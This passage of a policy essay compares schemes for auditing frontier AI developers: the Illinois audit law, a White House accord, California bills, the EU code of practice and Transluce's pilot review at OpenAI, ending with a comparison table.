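The lowest level on the scale is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. At the highest level, auditors would continuously verify a developer's claims, using methods that still work if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that, as well as its models, auditors examine the organisation itself, including how it makes safety decisions, protects its information and uses its models internally.

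Because the top two levels aren't feasible yet, the paper calls for research on making AI developers easier to audit. To rule out serious deception, an auditor would need records that the developer can't alter, such as a trustworthy account of what every chip was running, and a way to search confidential files without exposing them. More documents wouldn't be enough, and the cloud bills and weight fingerprints discussed earlier fall far short because they can confirm only a few facts. There are also too few auditors to work continuously at several companies.

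Financial auditors normally offer a single level of assurance, called reasonable assurance, on a company's yearly accounts. Several levels make more sense for AI as long as few AI reviews can offer reasonable assurance. The main risk of having several levels is that a developer will advertise the audit without stating its level. Illinois could reduce that risk by requiring the lead auditor's signed statement to include the level.

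Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that Brundage cofounded to promote such audits. Financial auditors mostly verify claims, while the Illinois audit is mostly an evaluation against standards, one of which is the developer's own framework. Someone approving a release needs both, because a developer can follow its framework perfectly and still publish a wrong incident rate.

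The paper's proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke a careless reviewer's accreditation. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord provides for such a body. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB, and this money might fund something similar. But the law sets up no regular program for inspecting audits, and its fines apply to developers, not auditors. A lead auditor who signs carelessly might be sued under another law, but the Illinois law gives them no licence that could be revoked.

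### Other models in California and Europe

California lawmakers have considered regulating the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, the bill AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. This is much less than inspection, but enrolment would give a future inspector a list of auditors to inspect. Another bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for the body that grants one most easily, so the state would have to watch those bodies closely.

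Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers write a "Model Report" supported by independent evaluations of the model and independent security reviews, according to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the code with several US state bills. This resembles a set of accounts with some outside confirmations attached, which are useful but aren't an opinion on the report as a whole. The memo favours recurring audits over transparency alone, and suggests that developers use the Model Report as a single file for meeting the requirements of several laws. That would save work, and an auditor would find it easier to check one file against the original records than to reconcile several versions.

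### Too weak or too early?

Critics of the accord think it requires too little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's first year will be a fair test of that description. Unless the auditors' findings become public, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the audits were rigorous.

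The Illinois law is binding, but its penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, paying the fine would be cheaper. A large developer probably wouldn't skip the audit openly, because the damage to its reputation would cost it more. It is more likely to hire a cheap, undemanding auditor, which the law does little to prevent. Only the state's attorney general, not users, can sue to enforce the law.

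Industry groups made the opposite complaint years earlier. In comments that NTIA collected, the trade association TechNet said that requiring independent audits of AI systems was premature, and the Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to be voluntary and companies to assess their own risks. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association called outside audits an immature way to find or reduce harmful bias. The Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues.

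The argument that AI audits are premature is partly right. There are no agreed criteria, few people can do the work, and a weak audit may reassure readers more than it should. NTIA also asks whether auditors could be liable for false assurance, which might discourage good firms from taking part until the rules are clearer. But waiting is unlikely to produce standards by itself, because people learn to audit something largely by trying. American accountants had been auditing for decades before the McKesson & Robbins fraud led them to insist on attending the stock count.

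The cost of an audit is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. Desai worries that smaller developers won't be able to afford assurance. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, though an exempt company could in principle train a dangerous model.

### The schemes compared

The table uses Transluce's pilot to represent current voluntary reviews, because its terms are public and unusually detailed.

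| Feature of a financial audit | Illinois law | White House accord | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires it | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| The auditor is independent | No financial interest or result-based pay | Yes, but the accord doesn't define independence | No fee, but OpenAI approves the staff |
| The auditor gets the necessary records | Yes, but the law doesn't mention interviews | Not specified | Partly: OpenAI decides on any extra access |
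| Detailed criteria that others wrote | No: largely the developer's own framework | No: the companies are still setting standards | No |
| The auditor examines internal controls | Yes | Yes | Partly: only OpenAI's alignment tests |
| The auditor signs a conclusion | Yes | Not specified | Transluce writes a report, not a standard opinion |
| Outsiders can read the result | Yes, with redactions | Not specified | Yes, with redactions and only for released models |
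| Someone inspects the auditor's work | No | No | No |
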